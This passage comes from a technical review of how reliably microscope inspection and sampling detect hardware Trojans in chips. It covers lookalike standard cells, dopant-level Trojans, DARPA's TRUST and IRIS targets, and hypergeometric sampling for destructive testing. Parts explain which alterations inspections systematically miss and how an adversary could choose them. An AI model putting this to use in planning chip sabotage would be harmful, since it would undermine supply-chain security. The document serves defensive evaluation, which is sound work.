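The new method compares each cell with the averaged via maps and checks whether another type fits clearly better than the one in the file. At 90 nm, it missed almost nothing except exchanges within the one identical pair. At 28 nm, it missed most exchanges within the five identical pairs and far fewer from the sixth pair onward, although the sixth to tenth pairs still scored 0.99. Exchanges on the 65 nm chip were harder to detect than its scores suggest. The method missed about 20% or fewer in eight pairs but about half in the other two, because bright specks in those photographs looked like vias.

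Dorschel and colleagues also reran the original search for the 24 replaced cells, and the new method found them all, including the three that the 2023 software had missed. The photographs therefore contained enough information to find every replaced cell, and the three misses came from the software. False alarms for replaced cells fell from 136 to 30 at 90 nm and from 343 to 91 at 28 nm, but rose from 11 to 16 at 40 nm. At 65 nm they rose from 6 to more than 5,000, so the team recommends using the old and new methods together.

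The method found all 24 changes, with an exact interval of 85.8% to 100%. But this was a weaker test than the first one, because the team developed the method on the same photographs and Moos, who had made the changes, was now a co-author. More importantly, the method misses nearly all exchanges within the identical pairs, and none of Moos's random choices was one of these. If he had picked all six replacements on the 28 nm chip from those five pairs, the score for that chip could have been close to zero, with the same microscope, photographs and software.

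The two cells in a pair do different things, so they must differ physically somewhere. Dorschel and colleagues limit their claim to the images they had. Some of the pairs with perfect scores show slight differences in the insulation between transistors, but it is unclear whether an inspector could use them. Removing the layers from the front and photographing the lowest metal wiring might separate some similar cells. The team expects little or no difference in this layer for others, such as the XOR and XNOR pair at 90 nm. They also doubt that a skilled person would do better than the software. These last judgments are reasonable, but the team did not test them.

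### Keeping lookalike cells out of the design

As a remedy, Dorschel and colleagues propose that designers stop using the cells that have a double. A designer can usually build the same logic from other cells, and design software already has a setting for forbidding particular cell types.

The team tried this on a processor design at 28 nm. It banned all nine cell types that make up the five identical pairs. Each type comes in eight variants, so the ban covered 72 cells. Area grew by 0.013%, timing changed by 0.047%, and power changed by 0.022%. These effects are negligible, and each library needs only one analysis.

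The ban works even though the factory still has the forbidden cells and an adversary could use them. An inverter can pass for a buffer only where the inspector expects that type of buffer. If the design contains no such buffers, the file will show something else where the inverter is, and the software can detect the mismatch.

However, the ban has to come before the factory makes the chip, so it cannot help a buyer of existing or off-the-shelf chips. It also removes only the identical pairs. Several pairs at 28 nm differ by a single via, and a laboratory with noisier photographs might confuse those too. Designers could ban more types, but that would add more overhead, which the team did not measure. Dorschel and colleagues would like factories to require every cell type in a library to have a visibly different pattern of vias.

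This assumes that the adversary only swaps cells from the factory's own library. A single person with access to the design files could do that, so it is a sensible case to prepare for. A hostile factory has many more options, and Dorschel and colleagues concede that no practical defense exists against an unrestricted adversary.

### Changes to doping

One of those options leaves the shape of every cell and wire unchanged. Factories add small amounts of other elements to silicon to control how it conducts, a step called doping. Some of these elements produce n-type silicon and others p-type, and the arrangement of the two types determines how a transistor behaves.

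In 2013, Becker, Regazzoni and colleagues argued in *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* that an adversary could sabotage a chip by changing only its doping. They accepted that electron-microscope inspection finds extra wires and transistors very reliably, but thought it would usually miss a change of doping, especially in small transistors. Their two examples, a weakened random-number generator and an encryption circuit that leaked its key, kept all the original wiring.

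The researchers demonstrated the effect on the circuit in simulation. They did not make a chip or photograph one, so they were assuming that inspectors would see nothing. They had some reason to assume this, since a commercial product already used a similar trick to hide circuits from competitors. They also allowed that a special setup might reveal the doping, but thought it impractical for a design with millions of transistors.

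Sugawara, Suzuki and colleagues tested the assumption in *Reversing Stealthy Dopant-Level Circuits* (2014). They used a 180 nm chip whose designers had included circuits that differed from one another only in their doping, to protect against copying. They polished the chip down to the contacts, the small metal plugs that touch the transistors, and photographed it.

The doping was visible through an effect called passive voltage contrast. The microscope's beam knocks electrons out of the surface and leaves it positively charged, unless the silicon underneath can supply more. Where the supply is poor, the surface stays charged, pulls some of the escaping electrons back, and looks darker. The doping around a contact affects the supply, so contacts with the same shape can differ in brightness.

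The small doped area under the contact and the larger region around it, called a well, can each be n-type or p-type, which gives four combinations to tell apart. At a magnification of 1,500, only one of the four stood out, but at 6,000 and above, all four had different shades. An optical microscope showed almost no difference between them.

Quadrupling the magnification requires up to 16 times as many pictures, because each picture covers a sixteenth of the area. In the longer journal version, *Reversing stealthy dopant-level circuits* (2015), Sugawara and colleagues estimated that an encryption circuit of about 15,000 gates would take 77 pictures at the lower magnification and more than 1,200 at the higher one. The laboratory also has to expose the contact layer cleanly, which inspecting only the metal wiring would not require.

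The reply shows that doping changes can be seen, but it doesn't show that an inspector would find one in a large modern chip. In *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST*, Dubrova, Näslund and colleagues (2015) considered finding one extremely difficult in practice, mainly because of the extra imaging. They did no imaging, so this is an informed opinion about cost. Dorschel and colleagues similarly think that imaging that reveals doping might distinguish some of their identical cells, but that getting uniformly good pictures across a whole die would be expensive.

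More recent work has partly extended the method to smaller features. DiBattista and colleagues describe using voltage contrast from the back of a 10 nm chip to locate the wells before removing any layers. Knowing where the wells are helps an analyst tell the two types of transistor apart, but this is only half the information that Sugawara and colleagues read from each contact. The next step in the procedure also etches away the transistors.

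Voltage contrast can also fail. In *Proof of Reverse Engineering Barrier* (2021), Farheen, Botero and colleagues studied dummy contacts, which look real but do not conduct. Designers can use them to mislead anyone who copies a chip. The researchers made real and dummy contacts, with a 17-nanometre insulating film inside each dummy. They varied the beam energy from 1 to 25 kiloelectronvolts and the time per pixel from 3 to 320 microseconds, and used two kinds of detector. The brightness of the real and dummy contacts overlapped so much that neither people nor pattern-recognition software could usefully separate them. Farheen and colleagues think that charge leaks across such a thin film, so the dummy behaves much like a real contact under the beam.

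Their sample was a simplified prototype with gold contacts, some of which had not formed properly, so the result may not carry over to a production chip. It still gives buyers reason to distrust any claim that one imaging technique exposes every change. Sugawara and colleagues point out that protecting a design conflicts with checking a chip, because methods that hide a circuit from competitors can also hide a Trojan from the customer.

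### Why inspecting more chips may not help

An inspection can miss a change by accident, for example because dust or a scratch hides it. According to Ruhr University Bochum, a single speck or hair can obscure a whole row of cells on a 28 nm chip. The dust will be somewhere else on the next chip, so inspecting that chip gives another chance of finding the change.

Other misses are systematic. If an inverter and a buffer look the same from the back on one chip, they look the same on every chip from that factory process, so a laboratory that repeats the inspection will make the same mistake again.

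Suppose that a laboratory misses 7.5% of alterations, as in the 2023 test, and that it inspects ten chips which all contain the same Trojan. If the misses are accidents, the chance of missing the Trojan in the first two chips is 0.56%, and the chance of missing it in all ten is about one in 178 billion. If instead the method cannot detect 7.5% of the possible alterations, the chance of missing a Trojan chosen at random is 7.5%, whether the laboratory inspects one chip or ten. An adversary who knows which alterations the method cannot detect will choose one of them, and the chance of missing it is then close to 100%, however many chips the laboratory destroys.

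Real misses are often a mixture of some that vary from chip to chip and some that repeat on every chip. The specks that caused errors in the new method at 65 nm would probably fall in different places on another chip, so inspecting several chips should help with those. It would help very little with the five identical pairs at 28 nm. The published tests can't show how many misses are of each kind, because each design had only one set of photographs. To find out, a laboratory would have to inspect several chips with the same alteration and see whether it misses the same cell each time.

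A single value of s, such as a detection target from DARPA's programs, can therefore mislead a buyer who puts it into a sampling formula. Using a separate value for each kind of change is safer. For a 28 nm chip inspected from the back, the tests support a high value for added cells and a fairly high one for most replaced cells. The value for exchanges within the five identical pairs should be close to zero, unless the designer has banned those cells. The value for a change to doping alone should also be close to zero, because nobody has shown that this kind of inspection can reveal one.

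A member of Puschner's team told COMPAMED that checking a few randomly selected chips could rule out a Trojan in a production batch with high probability. This is true only for alterations that the inspection can reveal, even if every chip in the batch contains the Trojan. To look for other alterations too, a buyer with ten chips to spare could have eight photographed from the back and two polished down to the contacts to check the doping. Two chips may be enough for the doping check if the adversary altered the whole lot, but if the adversary altered only some of the chips, both could easily be clean.

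## What DARPA's TRUST and IRIS programs set out to measure

About fifteen years before Puschner and colleagues searched for 40 changes in four chips, DARPA began paying contractors to look for alterations built into real chips. For this program, TRUST in Integrated Circuits, DARPA set targets for how many alterations contractors should find, how many false alarms they could raise and how long they could take. The targets apply to single transistors, not whole chips. For a second program, IRIS, DARPA promised results from "a limited number of samples", but the phrase referred to how chips age, not to sabotage.

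### The TRUST program

Dean Collins of DARPA said in Defense One's *Building trust into integrated circuits* (2008) that companies could already take a chip apart and report exactly what was in it, but that the work could take six months. DARPA wanted the answer much sooner, and it wanted to give the officials who buy chips a number for how far they could trust one. The program was for commercial chips and chips from factories outside the Trusted Foundry Program, which DARPA did not intend to replace.

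Defense Industry Daily's *Secure Semiconductors* lists the main contracts. In October 2007 DARPA awarded Raytheon an $11.9 million contract and the University of Southern California a $13 million contract to make test chips. Raytheon received another $10.7 million for each of the next two phases, the last of which was due to end in February 2011.

*Trust in Integrated Circuits* (Collins, 2008) describes how DARPA divided the work. MIT Lincoln Laboratory led a red team, a group that plays the adversary. The University of Southern California's Information Sciences Institute (ISI) produced the test chips and software, and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory worked out how to score the results. Raytheon led the largest group of contractors. ISI also worked on X-ray analysis with Stanford, Argonne National Laboratory and the microscope company Xradia, so it both made test chips and developed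 a way to inspect them. Collins doesn't explain how DARPA kept the two roles apart.

The contractors had three tasks, which match the three cases in Collins's 2007 briefing. They had to check the design of a custom chip, check a custom chip made in an untrusted factory, and check FPGAs, chips that the buyer configures after manufacture by loading a file.

Collins called the factory task "basically a combined destructive and non-destructive reverse engineering task". The main difficulties were the time the destructive part took and the lack of effective non-destructive measurements. The chips had features of 90 nm or less and nine or more layers, and contractors had to do the delayering "on only one device".

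That last requirement is strict, because laboratories like to have a spare die for every layer. It avoids judging a composite of several dies, but if the laboratory ruins a layer, it cannot photograph that layer on another die.

The result also applies only to the chip that was taken apart. To extend it to other chips, a contractor would need non-destructive measurements that linked them to that one. Collins's 2007 briefing listed as open challenges how effective such measurements are and whether all the chips on a single wafer are identical. DARPA's published goals included no numerical target for the wafer question.

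### Targets for single transistors

The targets for the first phase appear in a paper from the Johns Hopkins team, Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale (2008), *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits*. For a chip from an untrusted factory, a contractor had to:

- detect 90% of the altered transistors;
- flag no more than 1 in 1,000 of the unaltered ones;
- do this on a chip with 100,000 transistors;
- finish within 480 hours, counting both human and machine time.

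The targets for FPGAs were the same. For custom chip designs, the detection target was 80%.

TRUST aimed to detect any change to a chip, whether or not it did harm. DARPA's *TRUST* page calls this a departure from the traditional approach, which looks for the Trojan itself. The inspector doesn't have to work out what an added circuit does. But factories also make innocent changes. Wilt and colleagues mention "fill and cheese", adjustments to the metal layers that help the factory polish them evenly. The comparison software has to ignore these, which gives an adversary a reason to make a Trojan look like one of these adjustments.

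A false-alarm rate of 1 in 1,000 transistors sounds low, but on a chip with 100,000 transistors it allows about 100 false alarms:

100,000 × 0.001 = 100

A method that barely met the target would therefore flag about 100 transistors on a clean chip. If the false alarms were independent, the chance of a clean chip producing none would be about 4 × 10<sup>−44</sup>. For nine out of ten clean chips to pass without a flag, the false-alarm rate would have to be about one in a million.

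So an analyst would still have to check every flagged transistor to decide which were real alterations. If an adversary had added 20 transistors, the list would contain about 18 real alterations and 100 false alarms. If the adversary had changed only one, there would be at most one real alteration to find alongside the 100 false alarms.

Tatum's 2015 master's thesis at the Air Force Institute of Technology, *Exploration of Digital Circuits and Transistor-Level Testing in the DARPA TRUST Program*, gives targets for all three phases. The last two rows of the table can be derived from the others.

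| | Phase 1 | Phase 2 | Phase 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered transistors detected | 80% | 90% | 99% |
| False-alarm rate per transistor | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Transistors on the chip | 100,000 | 1 million | 50 million |
| Time allowed | 480 hours | 240 hours | 120 hours |
| False alarms allowed on a clean chip | 100 | 100 | 50 |
| Transistors checked per hour | 208 | 4,167 | 416,667 |

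Wilt and colleagues give the 80% figure in Phase 1 for chip designs, so the later detection targets may also be for designs. The factory targets for Phases 2 and 3 could have been different.

The permitted false-alarm rate fell by a factor of 1,000 between the first phase and the last, but the chips grew by a factor of 500, so the number of false alarms an analyst might have to sort through on a clean chip only halved. The biggest change was in speed, which had to rise 2,000-fold. This was very ambitious, since more than a decade later Puschner and colleagues needed 36 hours of microscope time for just the bottom layer of a chip with 1.5 million cells.

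### How much evidence a target needs

Wilt and colleagues wanted enough evidence to be 90% confident that a method's true detection rate was at least 90%. Finding nine out of ten altered transistors would not be enough, because a contractor whose method had a lower true rate could get that result by luck.

If the true detection rate is exactly 90% and each transistor is an independent trial, the method would find all of 10 altered transistors 35% of the time, so a perfect score on 10 proves little. It would find all of 20 about 12% of the time, and all of 22 just under 10% of the time. By the usual calculation, a contractor would therefore have to find 22 out of 22.

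Wilt and colleagues put the minimum at 21, all of which must be found. Their number is slightly lower because their formula is equivalent to assuming, before the test, that every possible detection rate is equally likely, but the difference hardly matters in practice.

A single miss makes the test much longer. By the same formula, a contractor who missed one altered transistor would need to find 36 out of 37. With 1,000 altered transistors, Wilt and colleagues calculate that the contractor would need to find 913, because a score of exactly 900 could easily come from a method whose true rate was a little below 90%. As the number of alterations grows, the required score approaches 90%. To show a true rate of 99%, the Phase 3 target, a contractor would need to find at least 229 altered transistors with no misses.

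The same reasoning applies to false alarms. To show with 90% confidence that the false alarm rate is below 1 in 1,000, a contractor could check 2,302 unaltered transistors and raise no false alarms. On a chip with 100,000 transistors, Wilt and colleagues allow up to 87 false alarms. The limit is lower than 100 because a method with a true rate of 1 in 1,000 would sometimes raise fewer than 100 by chance.

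One test chip can therefore supply all the evidence if the method judges transistors one by one. A method that can't do this might measure a property of the whole chip, such as an electrical signature, and return a single verdict of "altered" or "unaltered", so each chip counts as one trial. Showing a false-alarm rate below 1 in 1,000 chips would then take about 2,302 clean chips with no false alarms, and showing a 90% detection rate would take 21 altered chips, all detected. A destructive method would destroy all of these chips.

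Some methods fall between these extremes and can narrow an alteration down to a small block. Wilt and colleagues calculate that a single chip with 100,000 transistors is enough if each block contains fewer than 43 transistors and the method raises no false alarms. The chip then has more than 2,300 blocks, and each counts as a trial.

A buyer might reasonably accept a higher false-alarm rate for whole chips than for transistors, since 1 in 1,000 chips is far stricter than 1 in 1,000 transistors. To show that a method wrongly flags fewer than 10% of clean chips, a tester would need to inspect only about 22 clean chips without a false alarm. Even that would be expensive if each inspection took weeks.

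Scoring each transistor as a separate trial made the tests practical, but it relies heavily on the trials being independent. Transistors on the same chip share the same polishing, microscope settings and software. Lookalike cells, for example, would cause the same misses every time. The 90% confidence therefore applies only to alterations like the ones in the test chip.

Wilt and colleagues discuss a related problem with combining methods. Two methods that each detect 90% of alterations will together detect 99% if their misses are independent, but still only 90% if they miss the same alterations. The team proposed estimating the combined rate with a Bayesian network, which models how likely various results are given one another. Such a model needs data on which alterations the methods miss together. Collins's briefing listed the independence of the measurements as another open challenge.

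### When a transistor score misjudges a chip

In 2007, Collins used an example to show how much a score depends on what the inspector counts. Two of a chip's million transistors are rogue, and both are in an adder, a circuit of 2,048 transistors that adds numbers.

One inspector examines individual transistors, finds one of the two rogue ones and wrongly flags four others. The detection rate is 50%, and the false-alarm rate is 4 in a million transistors. Another inspector tests what the circuits do, notices that the adder gives wrong answers and flags the whole adder. The detection rate is now 100%, because both rogue transistors are in the adder. But the inspector has also flagged the adder's 2,046 good transistors, for a false-alarm rate of about 2 in 1,000.

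Both inspectors fail the Phase 1 factory targets, the first for detecting too few altered transistors and the second for flagging too many good ones. But both have found real evidence that someone altered the chip, which is what a buyer most needs to know when deciding whether to accept it.

Knowing where a chip was altered is still useful. Tatum points out that an analyst who knows which transistors an adversary changed may be able to work out where in the supply chain the change was made and what the next attack might look like. And the second inspector succeeds only because the adder gives wrong answers even without a trigger.

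A score per transistor does not translate directly into a score per chip. The chance of catching a Trojan made of several altered transistors depends on whether the misses are independent, as with the changes in Puschner and colleagues' test, and on whether the analyst recognizes the real alteration among the false alarms. Collins listed the relationship between the two scores as a challenge too. The Johns Hopkins team had worked out formulas for it in an earlier paper, but formulas can't replace the missing data on how misses cluster or how well analysts separate real alterations from false alarms.

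Neither kind of score applies to the rest of the delivery. *The Hunt for the Kill Switch* (Adee, 2008) reports that DARPA began the qualifying rounds in January 2008 by sending three contractors four identical versions of a chip containing malicious circuitry. The contractors had until the end of May to find as many insertions as they could. Because the versions were identical, it made no difference which one a contractor took apart.

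The program also measured the time needed to establish trust in a *design*. Wilt and colleagues argued that every design passing through untrusted hands needs its own check, since an adversary may have left earlier ones alone. The same argument applies to individual chips, but a contractor could have met all the program's targets without checking whether two chips from the same wafer matched.

### What TRUST achieved

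DARPA does not appear to have published the contractors' scores. Its page on TRUST describes the tightening targets but gives no results, so outsiders can't tell which targets the contractors met, or on which kinds of alteration. The 90% and 99% figures are goals, and a buyer should not use them as measured sensitivities.

The Air Force Research Laboratory had adopted a process developed under TRUST, but nobody had tested it on real-world circuits beyond the program's own test cases, according to Seery's Air Force Institute of Technology thesis, *Complex VLSI Feature Comparison for Commercial Microelectronics Verification* (2014). Seery set out a procedure for applying the software to chips from questionable sources.

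Tatum looked for weaknesses in one step of the TRUST process, the comparison of two netlists. In one experiment, Tatum drew the wire between two inverters in four ways: normal, wide, long, and both long and wide. Tatum concluded that the process did not effectively check for errors in such wires. The process also missed parasitic capacitance, the unwanted storage of charge between neighboring parts of a circuit, which can make a chip fail even when all its connections are correct.

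These experiments were run in design software on circuits of a few gates, with no microscope pictures, so they don't measure how well a laboratory would do with a real chip. They do show a risk in reducing a chip to a list of connections, because a saboteur can thin a wire to make it wear out early without changing the connections. A laboratory that compares the wire's shape with the layout file might notice the change if its pictures are sharp enough and its software doesn't filter out the difference as a ragged edge.

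### What IRIS was for

In September 2010, DARPA asked for proposals for a second program, Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS). *IRIS Test Article Generation* (2011), a DARPA contracting notice, describes the program's two aims separately.

One of DARPA's aims was to find non-destructive ways to determine what a chip does and whether anyone had maliciously modified it. DARPA's *IRIS* page adds that the techniques should work with only limited specifications. This makes the problem harder than the factory task in TRUST, where the contractor had the layout file. An inspector would have to image the chip without ruining it, recognize its transistors, work out how they connect and infer the circuit's purpose.

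The other aim was to predict how long a chip would last, using "a significantly reduced number of samples". This is the only part of the notice that mentions samples.

DARPA's work on small samples was about aging, and a sample is a much better guide to aging than to Trojans. DARPA's descriptions don't support the conclusion that it was developing a way to examine a few chips for Trojans and certify the rest. If a non-destructive inspection works, the buyer can in principle apply it to every chip and doesn't need to rely on a sample.

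### Why a few chips can reveal aging but not sabotage

DARPA named four ways chips wear out. In negative bias temperature instability, heat and voltage gradually shift the point at which a transistor switches. In hot carrier injection, fast-moving charges lodge in a transistor's insulation and change how the transistor behaves. Time-dependent dielectric breakdown is the eventual failure of that insulation. In electromigration, current slowly pushes metal atoms along a wire until it thins and breaks.

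All four follow from physics that chips of the same design and process share. Engineers can speed up the wear with extra heat or voltage, measure it, and use a model to estimate how long the chip would last under normal conditions. Each chip tested gives a value on a scale, and the spread of these values is a guide to the spread among the untested chips.

Suppose that engineers test ten chips and estimate their lifetimes at 20 years on average, with a standard deviation of 2 years. If lifetimes follow a bell curve and the ten are a random sample, a standard formula gives a lower limit for the rest:

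lower limit = average − 3.98 × standard deviation = 20 − 3.98 × 2 ≈ 12 years

The multiplier of 3.98 applies to a sample of ten. The engineers can be 95% confident that at least 99% of the chips will last more than 12 years. They can draw useful conclusions about thousands of chips from ten because the measurements show how much the chips vary, and they use the bell curve to estimate lifetimes beyond the range of the sample.

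An inspection for Trojans gives no such measurements, because a chip either contains the alteration or does not. If a laboratory takes apart ten chips and finds them all clean, its pictures will look the same whether the adversary altered none of the remaining chips or fifty of them. There is no curve to extend, because the adversary decides how many chips to alter.

If chip lifetimes vary from wafer to wafer, an aging prediction based on ten chips from one wafer will understate the spread. The bell curve may also be wrong in the tail that contains the earliest failures. A buyer can reduce these problems by sampling more wafers and checking the predictions against chips that have failed.

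The prediction is unreliable if someone has sabotaged the chips' lifetimes. USC Viterbi's *Good Chip, Bad Chip, Evil Chip* (2011), an article from the engineering school that ISI belongs to, includes an "intentionally reduced lifespan" among the changes that worried IRIS researchers. A small sample would probably reveal the sabotage if an adversary shortened the life of every chip. But if the adversary altered only one chip in a hundred, the ten tested chips would most likely all be normal, and the prediction of 12 years would be wrong for the altered chips. ISI lists a separate DARPA project, TERCI, on identifying tampering with reliability.

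### What IRIS produced

ISI again made the test material, under a contract worth $14.9 million over two phases, according to DARPA's award notice. ISI could deliver finished chips, or design files for custom chips or FPGAs. USC Viterbi reported that ISI would supply about ten designs in three years.

Unlike researchers who can only edit the layout file of an existing chip, ISI could plan an alteration in advance and have a factory build it, because it ran MOSIS, a service that arranges low-cost chip manufacturing. Contractors then worked with a real altered chip, including its dust, noise and manufacturing variations. *IRIS (Integrity and Reliability in Integrated Circuits) Test Article Generation (ITAG)* (Draper and French, 2015) describes the purpose of the work, but its public summary contains no detection rates.

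The other contractors included Raytheon, which received an award of $10.0 million, according to DARPA's *Integrity and Reliability of Integrated CircuitS (IRIS)* (2011). Separate DARPA notices record awards of $2.3 million to Case Western Reserve University and $1.8 million to Orora Design Technologies.

The best-documented equipment from IRIS is a scanning optical microscope built by the research institute SRI International. DARPA (2014) announced that SRI had provided one to the Naval Surface Warfare Center in Crane, Indiana. It uses a very narrow infrared laser beam to scan a chip without destroying it, and gives information about how the chip is built and how its circuits work, down to single transistors. The Navy planned to use the microscope for forensic work, including on chips that police and other agencies had confiscated.

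DARPA's headline was about identifying counterfeits, which is easier than finding a small Trojan. A counterfeit may be an old chip sold as new or a different chip under a false label, so it can differ from the real one in many places. The announcement gives no error rates for either problem. Infrared light shows less fine detail than an electron microscope, but it may reveal how a working circuit responds, which can't be seen in an electron-microscope picture of a dismantled chip.

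Diálogo Américas, a magazine published by the US military's Southern Command, reports that researchers from Crane, the Air Force Research Laboratory and ISI examined some chips that were behaving erratically. Using a non-destructive technique, they found the exact design fault responsible and corrected it. This is good evidence that the tools can trace a known problem to its source. But the researchers knew to look for a fault because of the erratic behavior, which a Trojan doesn't cause until it is triggered.

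*Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses*, a paper listed among SRI's publications, describes software that works out what a circuit does by searching its netlist for familiar components such as adders and subtractors. Without human help, the software identified the function of 45% to 93% of the gates in a set of test circuits. On a much larger, commercial-scale design with more than 375,000 logic elements, it covered 68% of the gates.

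That greatly helps an analyst who would otherwise face a list of unlabelled gates, and the paper reports that the software made Trojans easier to find. But if the same share held for all the logic elements in the large design, about 120,000 would remain unexplained, and a Trojan might need only a few hundred. The software also starts from a complete netlist, so these percentages exclude any errors made while imaging the chip.

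DARPA continued the program into a third phase. DARPA's *Integrity and Reliability of Integrate CircuitS (IRIS)* (2016) lists a $2.3 million award to Boeing in March 2016, with an option for another $2.1 million, and a DARPA notice from the same month lists an award of about $690,000 to the University of Southern California. A smaller project, recorded in the Arizona Board of Regents' *Integrity and Reliability of Integrated Circuits (IRIS) Phase III*, ran until May 2018.

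DARPA now lists IRIS as complete. As with TRUST, DARPA does not appear to have published how many of the alterations in ISI's test chips the contractors found, how many false alarms they raised, or how closely their predicted lifetimes matched the real ones.

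## What a clean sample says about the rest of the lot

A clean sample is stronger evidence that the remaining chips are unaltered if the sample was more likely to include an altered chip had the lot held any. That likelihood depends on the size of the lot (N), the number of altered chips in it (a) and the number the laboratory destroys (t). The buyer knows N and t but has to guess a.

### The chance of drawing an altered chip

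Suppose that a lot of 1,000 chips holds ten altered ones and the laboratory destroys five, picked at random. The first chip is unaltered with a probability of 990/1,000. If it is, 989 of the remaining 999 chips are unaltered, so the second is unaltered with a probability of 989/999, and so on:

990/1,000 × 989/999 × 988/998 × 987/997 × 986/996 ≈ 0.951

There is therefore a 95.1% chance that all five are unaltered, and a 4.9% chance that the sample includes at least one altered chip.

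The general formula comes from counting samples. Write C(n, k) for the number of ways to choose k things from n. The laboratory could draw C(N, t) different samples, all equally likely, and C(N − a, t) of them contain only unaltered chips. So

chance of drawing no altered chip = C(N − a, t) / C(N, t)

Statisticians call this a hypergeometric probability. If only a small part of the lot is altered, a simpler formula is close enough. Each altered chip escapes the sample with a probability of 1 − f, where f is the sampling fraction t/N, so all of them escape with a probability of about

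(1 − f)<sup>a</sup>

In the example, the shortcut gives 0.995<sup>10</sup>, which is also 0.951. It is inaccurate when much of the lot is altered. With 500 altered chips and five destroyed, it gives an 8.2% chance of missing every altered chip, while the exact figure is 3.1%.

If only one chip is altered, the chance of drawing it is exactly t/N. The table shows the chance of drawing at least one altered chip from a lot of 1,000, and the number of chips the laboratory would have to destroy to raise that chance to 95%.

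| Altered chips | 5 destroyed | 10 destroyed | 50 destroyed | 100 destroyed | 200 destroyed | Needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 1.0% | 5.0% | 10.0% | 20.0% | 950 |
| 5 | 2.5% | 4.9% | 22.7% | 41.0% | 67.3% | 450 |
| 10 | 4.9% | 9.6% | 40.3% | 65.3% | 89.4% | 258 |
| 50 | 22.7% | 40.3% | 92.8% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | 57 |
| 100 | 41.0% | 65.3% | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 29 |
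| 500 | 96.9% | 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 5 |

A sample of five chips is very likely to include an altered one if half the lot is altered, but unlikely to if only ten chips are. If 10% of the chips are altered, the chance is about 41% whether the lot holds 1,000 chips or 100,000. But if the adversary altered only ten chips, the chance depends on the size of the lot, falling from 4.9% with 1,000 chips to 0.05% with 100,000.

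These figures assume that the buyer rejects the whole lot if the laboratory finds a single altered chip, a rule known as a zero-acceptance plan. Some plans for ordinary defects tolerate a few bad units, but tolerating any makes little sense for sabotage, because even one Trojan shows that an adversary had access to the chips.

### How much of a batch the laboratory would have to destroy

*TPAD* (Wu, Ganesan and colleagues, 2015) makes the same calculation for larger batches. It proposes a different defense, extra circuits that check a chip's results while it is running, and uses the calculation to show where destructive testing falls short. It assumes that inspecting an altered chip always reveals the Trojan, and that the tester then stops and rejects the batch. The table compares the paper's sampling fractions for a 99% chance of detection with those from the formula.

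| Batch | Altered chips | Share destroyed, as printed | Share destroyed, recomputed | Chips destroyed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 50 | 8% | 8.8% | about 8,800 |
| 10,000 | 5 | 58% | 60.2% | about 6,020 |
| 10,000 | 1 | 99% | 99% | 9,900 |

The printed figures for the first two batches are slightly low, perhaps because the team read them off its graph. Destroying 8% of the first batch would give a 98.5% chance of detection, and destroying 58% of the second would give 98.7%. The difference doesn't affect the argument.

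Altered chips make up 0.05% of each of the first two batches, yet testing would destroy well over half of the smaller batch. A batch with 50 altered chips gives the laboratory 50 chances of drawing one, so each chance can be much smaller than in a batch with only five. This is a problem for armed forces, which tend to order custom chips in small numbers.

Wu and colleagues conclude that destructive methods are ideal when all or most of a batch contains a Trojan, and that buyers need non-destructive methods when the batch is small or few chips are altered. The arithmetic clearly supports the first conclusion. It also shows that destructive sampling works poorly in the second case, but it does not show that any non-destructive method would find the Trojan.

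### Allowing for missed alterations

A laboratory can sample an altered chip and miss the alteration. How much this matters depends on whether the misses are accidental, such as those caused by dust on one chip, or systematic, such as those caused by two cells that look the same on every chip.

Take accidents first. An altered chip is in the sample with probability f, and the laboratory then notices the alteration with probability s, the sensitivity. The chip therefore escapes with a probability of 1 − sf. If misses on different chips are independent,

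chance of detection ≈ 1 − (1 − sf)<sup>a</sup>

For systematic misses, s means the probability that the method can reveal this particular alteration at all, so

chance of detection = s × (1 − C(N − a, t) / C(N, t))

The part in brackets cannot exceed 1, so the chance of detection cannot exceed s. The next table applies both formulas to a lot of 1,000 chips, ten of them altered, with a sensitivity of 80%. It uses exact values for the independent misses.

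| Chips destroyed | No misses | Independent misses | Systematic misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.9% | 3.9% | 3.9% |
| 10 | 9.6% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 65.3% | 56.7% | 52.2% |
| 500 | 99.9% | 99.4% | 79.9% |
| 1,000 | 100% | over 99.9% | 80.0% |

In small samples the two kinds of miss have almost the same effect, because the laboratory will rarely draw more than one altered chip and so rarely gets a second opportunity to detect one. The chance of detection is then roughly a × s × t / N. Doubling the number of chips inspected raises this chance about as much as doubling the sensitivity, so a buyer could reasonably choose a quicker, rougher inspection of more chips.

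That advice is wrong if the adversary altered every chip in the lot and the inspection method consistently misses the alteration, because inspecting ten chips then reveals no more than inspecting one.

### What "95% confidence" means

Suppose a laboratory destroys ten chips from a lot of 1,000 and finds them all clean. If its method never misses an alteration, it can report with 95% confidence that no more than 257 of the chips were altered. This limit is the largest number of altered chips that would still leave at least a 5% chance of drawing ten clean ones. That chance is just over 5% with 257 altered chips and just under 5% with 258.

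The 95% describes how well the rule performs over many lots. A buyer who applied the rule to many lots, each with 258 or more altered chips, would reject at least 95% of those lots on average. The Department of Defense's *Double Sampling Plan* (1991) states this kind of guarantee in its heading: "90 percent confidence of rejecting lots having 10 percent or more defectives".

Under the plan, the inspector examines 34 items from a lot of 401 to 10,000. The lot passes if none is defective and fails if four or more are. If one, two or three are defective, the inspector examines another 34 and passes the lot if the two samples contain no more than three defective items in total. A large lot with exactly 10% defective items would pass about 9% of the time, so the heading is accurate. A lot with 1% defective items would pass 99.5% of the time. This is consistent with the heading, but a reader who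 sees only "90 percent confidence" could easily miss it.

The result for the ten clean chips is just as easy to misread. It doesn't mean the lot has a 95% chance of being clean. If the lot held ten altered chips, the laboratory would still have a 90.4% chance of drawing ten clean ones. The share of accepted lots that are bad depends on how often lots are sabotaged, so the result doesn't mean that 5% of them are bad either. The share is zero if nobody ever sabotages a lot and 100% if an adversary puts ten altered chips in every one.

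For a large lot, the limit depends only on the number of clean chips. If a share p of the lot is bad, t chips will all be clean with a probability of about (1 − p)<sup>t</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives

p = 1 − 0.05<sup>1/t</sup>

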